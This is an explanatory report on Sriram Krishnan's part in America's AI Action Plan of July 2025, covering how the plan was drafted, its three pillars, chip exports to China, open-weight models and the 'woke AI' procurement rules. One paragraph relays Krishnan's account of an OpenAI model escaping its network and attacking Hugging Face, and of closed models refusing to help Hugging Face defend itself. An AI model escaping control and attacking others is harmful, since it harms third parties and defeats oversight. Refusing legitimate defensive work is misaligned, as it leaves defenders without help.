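# Sriram Krishnan's role in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025

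## Krishnan's appointment and the writing of the plan, January to July 2025

"Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" is the Trump administration's strategy for artificial intelligence, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. The 28-page plan makes more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Sriram Krishnan, a technology executive and venture capitalist, was then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. He worked on the plan and became one of its main public advocates. It is hard to say how much of the plan is his own work, because five people can claim some credit for it and accounts of the writing differ.

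### The orders behind the plan

Under President Biden, the main federal policy on AI was Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* describes as a broad set of safety, security and civil rights requirements for AI systems. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".

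The new order (Federal Register, 2025) declared a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave three officials 180 days to write an action plan for achieving it: the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser. The same three had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might obstruct the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions. This part of the order took effect immediately, so the government began dismantling the old policy six months before it had a written plan for the new one.

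The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), directed by the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, led the work on the plan. In February it asked the public for ideas through NITRD, a federal research-coordination office. NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) already indicated much of what the plan would contain, stating that the plan was meant to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". The law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 replies in March, a few days after the deadline. The White House (2025) put the number at more than 10,000 when it published them in April.

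IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 comments from organisations and more than 9,000 from individuals, nearly all of whom worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work. The plan does not mention copyright. It also omits the national privacy law and the guardrails on high-risk uses that many organisations wanted, but it includes their requests for AI education and a stronger electricity grid. The comments seem to have influenced mostly the plan's details. Dean Ball, the OSTP adviser who did most of the drafting, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that a small number were extremely useful, including some very specific ones on power for data centres. Dairy farmers' groups also commented. Ball wanted a section on agriculture but did not have enough proposals he was confident in.

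The plan has no legal force, and Trump did not sign it. An executive order is a signed instruction from the president that binds federal agencies but does not make new law for private firms. Executive orders typically use the word "shall", while the plan, according to Ball, uses "should". On the day of the plan's release, Trump signed three executive orders that made some of its recommendations binding on federal agencies.

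### Krishnan's first months

Krishnan had spent most of his career building consumer and advertising products. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by a group that tracks officials' corporate ties, lists jobs at Microsoft, Facebook, Snapchat, Yahoo and Twitter. In 2021 he became a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, and in 2023 he opened its London office. He left the firm in November 2024. David Sacks, the investor and podcast host whom Trump had chosen as his adviser on AI and crypto, recruited him. That December, Trump announced that Krishnan would join the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and work closely with Sacks.

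Krishnan described the job in *Inside White House AI Policy*, an interview he recorded for the Law Disrupted podcast in July 2026, about a month after leaving. His account begins a few hours before he took office, when officials "all the way to the Oval Office" wanted to know about DeepSeek, a new Chinese model, and whether its makers could really work so cheaply. He went in on a guest pass to brief them.

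About three weeks later, in February 2025, he was in Paris for an international AI summit. After Vice President Vance's speech, he spent the day with ambassadors, many of whom he remembers being angry that the Biden administration had restricted their countries' access to American technology. They complained that the United States would not sell its allies things an American teenager could get. According to the Revolving Door Project, the US delegation included nobody from the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

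Krishnan says that Trump rescinded an executive order that had made it hard for allies to get the technology, but Order 14110 was not an export rule. He is probably thinking of the "diffusion rule", a Commerce Department regulation from the last days of Biden's term that sorted countries into tiers for buying AI chips. Ball, who also dealt with foreign governments, recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* that the rule was always at the top of their list of complaints, and that putting Brazil and India in the second tier had done needless damage.

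In May 2025 Krishnan joined the American delegation to the Middle East ahead of Trump's visit, and discussed the spread of American AI with Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. Ball worked on the parallel negotiations with the United Arab Emirates. By his account, the Emirates would get large data centres built on American technology and would invest a similar amount in the United States. The Commerce Department was still settling the security conditions when Ball left government in August. Krishnan's travel matters for the question of authorship because it took him away from Washington during the months of drafting. It also gave him a case for selling American AI widely, which he went on making in public.

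### How the text took shape

Kratsios hired Ball to OSTP from the Mercatus Center, a think tank, after Ball published an essay in November 2024 on what the new administration should do about AI. Ball started in April 2025, more than two months after the order. He told Statecraft that he had done most of the research before he joined, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that notes he had made in February for the public request for comments were already close to the final plan. By late April, two or three weeks into the job, he had a draft that he estimates was between two-thirds and three-quarters of the published version.

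Getting agencies to agree to the plan then took about two and a half months. Normally the White House would convene every agency with a stake in a policy and circulate drafts to all of them. Ball avoided this because he thought comments from the whole government on every part of the strategy would cause leaks and delay and kill some of the better ideas. Each objective in the plan consists of a heading, a paragraph and a list of recommended actions, so he could divide the text by objective and send each agency only the parts that named it or touched its work. An agency got the full list for an objective even if only one action concerned it, and the Commerce Department ended up seeing nearly everything. Ball compares the process to between 20 and 40 small reviews running in parallel.

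Offices inside the White House received the complete text about a month before release and could comment on all of it. The agencies saw the whole plan only at the end, and even then Ball asked them to approve only their own parts. He also visited agencies in person to win over their leaders, which mattered because OSTP controls almost no money and cannot order anyone to do anything. OSTP had perhaps 25 or 30 staff when Ball left, and he had heard that it had about 150 under Biden.

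Ball used AI models while working on the plan, but he says no AI wrote or edited any of it. The White House does not allow AI models on its computers, and draft policy may not leave those computers, so he described ideas to a model in general terms and had it play the sceptical agency lawyer he was about to meet. The executive orders went through the ordinary, slower review because they would bind the agencies.

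Ball's influence came from what he calls holding the pen, which meant that when two agencies wanted incompatible changes, the person with the document decided. OSTP held the pen throughout, and Ball held it himself for "the vast majority of that process."

### Who wrote the plan

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the introduction, so CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, names them as the authors. But they held the three offices that Order 14179 had made responsible for the plan, and their signatures are little evidence of who wrote what. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, became acting national security adviser only in May 2025, when most of the text already existed. At the launch, Sacks said in a statement reprinted by the law firm Katten that Trump had "directed us to produce this Action Plan".

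Journalists divided the credit in other ways. In *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, published in Fortune on launch day, Goldman (2025) wrote that Sacks, "along with" Krishnan, had produced the report over six months. A day later, in *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation*, Edwards (2025) credited Kratsios and Sacks. Neither article mentions Ball or explains how the plan was written. The strongest claim for Krishnan, that he "largely developed" the plan, is in the show notes to his Law Disrupted interview. Krishnan himself recalls that Trump "gave us four to five months" to come up with it and says he is "very proud of it", but he does not say that he drafted it or describe any of the drafting.

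Ball's account deserves the most weight on how the text was written, since it is the only one with any detail about that. He has reasons to remember his own part as large, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that he was "not the single author", that many people contributed a lot and that he cleared his process with people above him. He never names Krishnan in more than four and a half hours across the two interviews. This is limited evidence that Krishnan played a small part, because Ball does not name Sacks either, and Sacks signed the plan.

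Much of the disagreement goes away once the different jobs are kept apart:

- Trump's order fixed the aim. Kratsios and Sacks had charge of the direction under it, and Krishnan very probably shared in this as Sacks's close colleague. He describes himself and Sacks as "a big part" of the administration's work on AI, with a firm view from the start that Biden's approach was wrong.
- Ball did most of the drafting, within OSTP. Krishnan may well have contributed language or comments, particularly in the month when White House offices had the full text, but nobody has described what he contributed.
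- Clearing the text with agencies was also mainly Ball's work.
- Promoting it fell to the senior officials at first. Ball left government within a month of the launch, and Krishnan stayed for almost another year to argue for the plan at conferences and abroad.

No passage of the plan can be traced to Krishnan on this evidence. The best candidates are the recommendations on exporting American AI to allies, which match what he says he learned in Paris, but Sacks and Ball held the same view, so the match does not show where the wording came from. "Helped to write" is a fair description of his role if it includes advice and direction. "Largely developed" is a stronger claim than any he or his colleagues have made in detail.

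### Industry ties and departure

The objection to Krishnan's role is that he came from Andreessen Horowitz, a firm with a large stake in AI policy. The Revolving Door Project points out that the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump political committee in the 2024 campaign and $12.5 million to Fairshake, a committee that the crypto industry backs. It also lists the firm's lobbying of Congress, including on AI in health care. It says Krishnan was "involved in drafting" the plan but identifies no recommendation that he shaped to suit the firm. If Ball's account is right, Krishnan had limited opportunity to shape the text in this way.

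The worry is more serious for the plan's overall direction. An investor in start-ups is likely to believe sincerely that start-ups do best with few rules, and that belief can shape a strategy without anyone deliberately doing anyone a favour. Ball's experience suggests that government does little to correct for this. He found that officials have no time to develop ideas in the White House and must arrive with them "fully baked", so the source of those ideas matters more.

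There is still a good case for hiring such people. The companies that build frontier models (AI models at or near the highest level of general capability) know far more about them than the government does. Ball said that working at the White House had not taught him tremendously more about those companies than an informed outsider knew. Company briefings for officials tended to follow a script for people with little background, and the companies' policy staff grew uneasy when he asked their researchers technical questions. An official who cannot ask such questions has to rely on the script. The DeepSeek briefing is a small example of the need for technical knowledge, since the White House had to find somebody that day who could explain what a new model meant. But Ball had that knowledge too, and he came from a think tank, so this is a case for hiring people who understand AI, not necessarily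 venture capitalists.

Krishnan announced on 6 June 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026), but wrote that he wanted to help tackle some of the large challenges facing America on AI. Sacks said that Krishnan would remain an outside adviser to the administration. In July Krishnan was still deliberately vague about his next job. The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* cites three people familiar with the matter and reports that he is raising a fund of around $500 million. It would invest mainly in AI companies at the growth stage or later. If he raises the fund while still advising the administration, he will have a direct financial interest in the policy he advises on, a more concrete conflict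 than his past at Andreessen Horowitz.

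## What the plan proposed and how Krishnan argued for it

Krishnan's share of the drafting is uncertain, but his public case for the plan closely follows its structure. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reports that at a Politico conference in September 2025, he reduced the plan to three steps: build infrastructure, let American model companies innovate, and get the world to use the American "stack". The stack is the whole set of products behind an AI service, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications.

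The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has a pillar for each step, although it puts innovation first. A president can use most of its tools without Congress. These include repealing rules, attaching conditions to grants, opening federal land and licensing exports.

### Innovation

The first pillar begins with deregulation. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and rules, would work with every agency to revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". OSTP would ask businesses and the public which rules those are. The plan also calls for reviewing every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, began under Biden, to check whether any rests on a theory of liability that burdens AI too heavily.

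The president cannot cancel state laws on his own, so the plan relies on federal funding. OMB would have agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award discretionary AI funding, and limit the funding if the state's rules may make it less effective. If agencies read that condition narrowly, a state law on AI in hiring would not affect a grant for AI weather research, but if they read it broadly, almost any strict AI law could cost a state money. The plan also says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that are not unduly restrictive, but it does not define them. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI rules interfere with its own duties, which could lead to pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law. Krishnan was blunter at the Politico event, saying "we don't want California to set the rules for AI."

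The pillar also supports open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. Start-ups can use such models without depending on one supplier, organisations with sensitive data can run them on their own machines, and academics can study them closely. The plan adds a strategic reason, which is that open models could become global standards, so America needs leading ones. It leaves the choice of whether to publish a model to the developer. The support it offers is indirect:

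- Commerce, OSTP and the National Science Foundation would help to create a financial market for computing power, with spot and forward contracts like those for commodities, so that small users need not sign long deals with the largest cloud companies.
- A pilot programme for researchers would offer more access to private computing, models and data.
- A Commerce agency, the NTIA, would bring companies together to encourage small businesses to use open models.

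None of this pays anybody to train an American open-weight model.

Much of the rest of the plan concerns the adoption of AI, and it treats slow adoption as a bigger obstacle than the technology itself. The Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission would set up "sandboxes" where companies can test AI tools if they share the results. Every agency would give frontier language models to staff whose work could benefit. The Treasury would clarify when employers can pay for AI training tax-free, and the Labor Department would set up a research hub on AI and jobs. The government would buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". One of the orders of 23 July made this last recommendation binding.

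### Infrastructure

The second pillar starts from the claim that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid rapidly. Its main proposals concern permitting. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they approve. The plan recommends new "categorical exclusions" for data centres, which would exempt whole classes of routine work from a full study. It would also put more data centre and energy projects through FAST-41, a federal process for coordinating permits, and it raises the possibility of a nationwide Clean Water Act permit that would let builders start without first notifying the government. Agencies with large landholdings would look for sites for data centres and the power stations to supply them. The plan would keep foreign adversaries' hardware and software out of all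 this infrastructure.

On electricity, the plan recommends keeping existing power stations open, managing demand from large users at peak times, and quickly connecting sources that can run on demand, including geothermal and nuclear power. The plan names a responsible agency for most of its other recommendations but not for these, which is a weakness because states and regional grid operators hold much of the authority over power generation in the United States.

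The plan relies on an existing subsidy scheme for chip plants. The Commerce Department's CHIPS Program Office would seek a better return for taxpayers and drop "extraneous policy requirements" from the projects it funds. The Labor Department would expand apprenticeships for the electricians and heating and cooling technicians that data centres need.

### Diplomacy and security

Under the third pillar, the Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" export packages, combining hardware, models, software and applications. Once it had chosen from the proposals, the State Department, the Export-Import Bank and other trade and development agencies would help close deals with any country "willing to join America's AI alliance". One of the July orders set up this programme. The State and Commerce Departments would also use bodies such as the United Nations and the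 International Telecommunication Union to argue against burdensome rules and against Chinese companies' influence on standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

The same pillar tightens export controls. Commerce, OSTP and the National Security Council would explore using location-verification features on advanced chips, and Commerce would work with intelligence agencies to find out where smugglers divert chips. Commerce would also write new controls on parts for chip-making machines, since existing rules cover the major systems but miss many of the parts. If allies undercut American controls, Washington could use tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to some goods made abroad with American technology.

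Under the plan, the United States would sell AI as widely as possible to friendly countries and deny "advanced AI compute" to adversaries. The plan does not say what to do about an older American chip that a Chinese company wants to buy. Officials were dealing with that question when the plan was released, and Krishnan soon had to defend their answer.

### Krishnan's case and his measure of winning

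At its strongest, Krishnan's case is that other countries will build with AI whatever Washington does, and will turn to Chinese suppliers if they cannot get American technology. Once a country had filled its data centres with American chips and its engineers had written software for them, switching would be expensive, and its spending would help pay for the next generation of American products. Broadband Breakfast reported that Krishnan gave the data centre agreement with the United Arab Emirates as an example.

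Light regulation fits the same argument, because companies can only win customers with products they can launch. Krishnan compared AI in 2025 to the internet in the 1990s and warned that heavy rules could stifle it, though he accepted a role for government in testing standards and in keeping sensitive equipment from adversaries. As an example, he later told Law Disrupted that he could not use Meta's Muse Spark model on a summer trip to Europe because Meta had found launching there too complicated.

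He also proposed a way to measure success. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, a report on his appearance at the outlet's September 2025 summit, he said that "the metric is market share" and suggested counting "token inferences". Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write. The count would add up the tokens that models process when people use them, and the American share would show who was ahead. Axios considered this aspirational because usage of Chinese technology is especially hard to measure. Open-weight models add to the difficulty because a company can run them on its own servers, where outsiders can't see how much it uses them.

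The idea itself also has a problem, which a hypothetical example shows. A country processes 100 billion tokens a day, 60 billion through American models on American chips and 40 billion through Chinese models on Chinese chips. Then a Chinese company releases a good open-weight model that runs well on American chips. Users who account for 15 billion tokens switch to it from American models and keep their American chips. Others, who account for 20 billion, switch from Chinese chips to American ones to run it.

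| Invented example, billions of tokens a day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| American models on American chips | 60 | 45 |
| Chinese models on American chips | 0 | 35 |
| Chinese models on Chinese chips | 40 | 20 |
| **US share, counted by chips** | **60%** | **80%** |
| **US share, counted by models** | **60%** | **45%** |

Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, would be happy with this, but OpenAI would not. A single figure for the whole stack needs a weight for each layer, and Krishnan gave none in Axios's account. Measuring revenue instead of tokens would change the result again. Chinese models can cost up to 50 times less than American ones, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), so a large share of tokens might bring in a small share of revenue.

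By July 2026 Krishnan was measuring America's lead differently. When the host of Law Disrupted, a Los Angeles lawyer, asked whether America was really ahead, Krishnan asked which models he and his clients used. The host said Claude and OpenAI's, and Krishnan then pointed to the size of American AI companies. One lawyer's experience and company sizes that reflect investors' hopes are much weaker evidence than the worldwide share Krishnan had proposed as a measure a year earlier.

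### Selling chips to China

If market share is the goal, sales to China count towards it. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fit within US limits for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. It then planned to take 15% of the revenue. At the Politico event, Krishnan said that China was getting only older chips, far less powerful than the best American ones and not "in enough quantity" to matter. For comparison, he said that Elon Musk alone planned to have a million of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips running by early 2026. At the Axios summit, he argued for the sales on the grounds that each one takes revenue from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and so slows their progress.

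Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke at the same summit and called the sales "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. He argued that even older chips help Chinese companies train better models, which compete with American ones. By that reasoning, sales would raise America's share of chips but lower its share of models. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, took a middle position, saying that the most advanced chips should stay under control but that there was room to spread American technology.

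The disagreement depends largely on what a Chinese company does when it cannot buy from Nvidia. If it buys a Huawei chip that would otherwise have gone unsold, Krishnan is right that an American sale costs Huawei money. But if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, the American sale costs it nothing and gives Chinese developers more computing power. Some evidence favours Krishnan. In September 2025 the Chinese government told the country's large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, which suggests that it also thought the purchases held back its own industry.

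Later evidence points the other way. In January 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule letting it review sales of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, case by case instead of presuming denial. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) cites a House committee report that by 11 May, Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, and the department had approved 879,868. Companies may inflate such requests if they expect only partial approval. Still, demand on that scale suggests that Chinese chipmakers were not meeting their customers' needs, which makes it less likely that each American sale displaced a Chinese one.

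The figures also weaken Krishnan's assurance about quantity. The number of approved chips was not far below the million he had cited to show how far ahead one American company would be. However, the H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, and approved sales are not always completed. Krishnan was still in office then, and Law Disrupted introduced him as having worked closely with the Commerce Department on export controls, but the H200 does not come up in the interview.

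Policy moved towards Amodei's position in November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported a 16 November rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training models in data centres abroad. It also requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Brazil's inclusion is awkward after Ball's criticism of how Biden's diffusion rule treated the country. The new rule makes American chips harder to buy in some of the markets the plan was meant to win, though it may well be justified.

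A day later Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The government still allows H200 sales case by case, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further limits were necessary. But *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three export bills to the annual defence bill. One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has not yet passed the package.

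The push in Congress does not mean that Amodei won the argument on its merits. It grew after a scandal over ties between Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. US officials are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

### The size of the lead and open-weight models

Krishnan told the Politico audience in September 2025 that the administration saw "an insurmountable lead" for the United States if it built decisively. In July 2026 he told Law Disrupted that America was "absolutely in the lead in the race, but we don't have a big lead".

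Twelve days before that interview, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released its model Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 when the evaluator Arena tested models on front-end coding. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less. Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. One evaluator's rankings do not prove that Moonshot had caught up in every area. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, made a more limited claim, telling his colleague Michael Froman that K3 was "likely the most capable Chinese model, and the best open-weight model".

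Krishnan's two statements are easier to reconcile if models are considered separately from chips, data centres and capital, where he still saw America ahead. He explained the small lead by saying that developers can build open-weight models that come very close to the frontier. But he also adjusted his emphasis to suit his argument. Earlier in the same interview, when opposing international regulation of AI, he spoke of "this amazing lead that we have".

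Moonshot published K3's weights the day before the interview, and Krishnan spent much of the interview explaining why open-weight models matter. He said many companies want to pay for a frontier model only when a task needs one. For other work, they want lower costs, control over the model and the freedom to adapt it. He thought American open-weight models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, Google's Gemma and a new one from the start-up Thinking Machines, were close to the Chinese ones "but probably not ahead". By his own measure, this is a serious problem, because businesses that choose a cheap open model for routine work will increasingly choose a Chinese one.

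Krishnan also made a security argument, based on an incident earlier that month. By his account, an OpenAI model broke out of the company's network and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. Leading closed models refused to help Hugging Face defend itself because the work looked like hacking, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model, which did the job well. The story shows the harm in refusing to help legitimate defenders. It is a weaker argument for open weights in particular, because American companies could also give vetted defenders closed models with fewer restrictions, and attackers can adapt an open model as freely as defenders can.

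Krishnan proposed a mild remedy. Sacks blamed American companies' guardrails and attacked "woke lobotomized models", while Krishnan praised a post by the investor Bill Gurley that ended, "We need to let the free market work" (Fortune, 2026). The plan had taken much the same approach a year earlier, calling for leading American open models but leaving companies to build them. By the summer of 2026, that approach had produced several respectable American models, but the best open model was Chinese.

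## The executive orders that carried out the plan

Each of the three orders Trump signed on 23 July 2025 served one pillar of the plan. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* reported that one created an American AI Exports Program, one opened federal land to data centres and their power supply, and one required agencies to use only "neutral, nonpartisan" AI models. Only the third order concerns the content of a model's answers.

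The exports order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 21 October 2025, to set up the programme and invite proposals for full-stack packages. Commerce opened the programme that month but first asked the public how it should work, so the department did not call for proposals until 2026.

The data-centre order covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or cost at least $500 million. Agencies had ten days to report which of their existing exemptions from full environmental study could apply. The order also revoked a Biden order that had offered federal land to data centres with conditions on clean energy and labour. A day later the Energy Department named four of its own sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The department had been preparing that choice since the spring, so the order did little to bring it about.

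### What the "woke AI" order requires

The third order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), begins by claiming that ideology built into a model distorts its output. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it defines broadly to include the suppression of facts about race or sex and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

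The order gives three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. This matches Google's Gemini, whose ability to generate pictures of people Google suspended in February 2024. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other groups. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Two of the three examples concern pictures, but the binding part of the order covers only large language models, which it defines by their ability to answer in natural language.

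Agencies may buy only language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

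Under the exception at the end of the second principle, a company could sell the government a model with a slant as long as it disclosed the slant. The order directs the budget office, OMB, to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to it), specifications or evaluations.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, has accused the administration of top-down censorship. That term is too strong for a purchasing rule that vendors can satisfy through disclosure. The order applies only to what the government buys, and any customer may refuse a product it considers unreliable. The order's opening section also calls for restraint in regulating the models that companies sell to everyone else. But the pressure on developers could still be real, depending on how agencies write and enforce their contracts.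 A developer that finds it cheaper to maintain one model than two may change the public version to suit its federal customer, and the only ideology the order names is one that the administration opposes.

The order covers executive and military departments, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations, and lets OMB make exceptions for national security systems. New contracts must require compliance with both principles. If a vendor commits a breach and does not fix it within a reasonable time, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor for taking the model out of service. Agencies must add these terms to existing contracts where practicable.

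### The budget office's guidance

OMB had 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to write guidance, and finished three weeks late. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the two principles almost word for word but drops "such as DEI" from the second. This makes the rule look more even-handed and removes the only example of an "ideological dogma".

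The guidance sets a low minimum for disclosure. An agency must ask every vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, resources for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more, perhaps because the public will use the model, can ask about system prompts, content filters, tests for political bias, and any changes the developer made to comply with a foreign government's rules. OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

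The guidance does not apply to AI that a contractor uses for its own administration or to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it for the latter. Agencies need not apply it to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, but they should check them before use. Most of the order's own examples come from image generators, but for these, agencies need only use the guidance to shape their requests for documents "where practicable".

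Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their procurement rules. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, thinks OMB trusts vendors too much (Hickok 2026, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*). She objects that companies test their own models, that OMB does not specify how detailed their documents must be, and that users' complaints usually go to the vendor rather than the government. She is right that a company has little reason to look hard for faults that could lose it a contract. But she goes too far in claiming that language models have no mechanism for determining whether something is factual. A model with a search tool can check an answer against sources, and OMB's list of optional disclosures includes features that make a model cite them.

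### How one department buys a model

The Energy Department issued its rules on 8 May 2026, two months after the deadline, in a letter to its contracting officers. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a full contract clause, which a hypothetical purchase can illustrate. Suppose the department wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about energy policy.

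1. Before inviting bids, the office that wants the chatbot assesses its effects on privacy, civil rights and cybersecurity, and decides what bias testing and human oversight it needs. If the office rates it "high impact", the department's chief AI officer must agree in writing and lawyers must review it.
2. Bidders submit a plan for testing and reducing bias, and describe where their data came from.
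3. The winner supplies an acceptable-use policy, an account of the chatbot's abilities and known failures, a description of how it handles data, and guidance for users. It cannot charge extra for any of these.
4. If the department asks, the vendor describes the system prompts and safety policies that affect the chatbot's behaviour, the adversarial tests it ran before launch and its monitoring since. If it built the chatbot on another company's model, it explains what it changed.
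5. The vendor checks every year that the chatbot still complies. It also gives written notice before any material change likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety.

One test in the clause uses "prompt pairs", two questions that differ only in their political direction. A tester might ask for the best case for building nuclear plants and then the best case for closing them. If, across many such pairs, the chatbot answers the first question fully and responds to the second with a lecture, the department can send a notice of non-compliance. The vendor then has a set period to produce a plan and fix the problem at its own expense. If it fails, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the chatbot's functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or terminate the contract.

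The clause is stricter than the order because it says default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. A vendor that openly discloses a slant could satisfy Trump's order and still breach this contract. The clause is milder in that it leaves out the charge for decommissioning. It also does not yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories, which are among the places in the department most likely to make serious use of AI.

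Vagueness causes more trouble in the proposed contract clause than in the order, because a vendor can now lose money over it. JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* asks how a contractor can know what counts as an "ideological dogma" or "ideological judgment". If a user asks about racial gaps in mortgage lending, for example, truth-seeking requires the model to report what researchers have found, including evidence of discrimination. But the order lists systemic racism among the concepts it treats as DEI, so an official could read an accurate summary of that research as a breach of neutrality. Prompt pairs do not settle this, because they can show that a model treats two sides differently but not whether the evidence justifies the difference.

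### GSA's retreat and the missing enforcement

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole government can use, took longer and made more changes. It published a draft clause in March 2026 and a revised one in June, which had drawn more than 75 comments by August. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the critics, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule, calling it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control. Nvidia complained that the draft put duties on publishers of open models who might never see any government data. Since those publishers could not meet the duties, agencies would have had to do without their models, even though the administration's plan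 encourages open-weight models.

Most of the cost to small developers is the fixed expense of compliance. If bias tests, documents and legal advice cost $200,000 a year, they take 20% of a $1 million contract and 0.2% of a $100 million one. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, warned GSA about disproportionate compliance burdens and asked it to phase the rules in. The order had partly addressed this by directing OMB to avoid "over-prescription" and allow for technical limits. A small company can produce OMB's four basic documents, but paying for annual retesting is harder.

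GSA issued its final version at the end of September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. A contractor must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have its model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still run its own automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time. The tests partly address Hickok's complaint about vendors assessing their own work. Companies can understand the new duty, but the policy does not define what counts as ideological in the government's tests.

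The final clause also reduces the burden on publishers of open models, because its duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and a formal rulemaking will follow. The Pentagon was even slower to act. Harper (2026) reported its memo to acquisition leaders in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* on 23 October, more than seven months after OMB's deadline.

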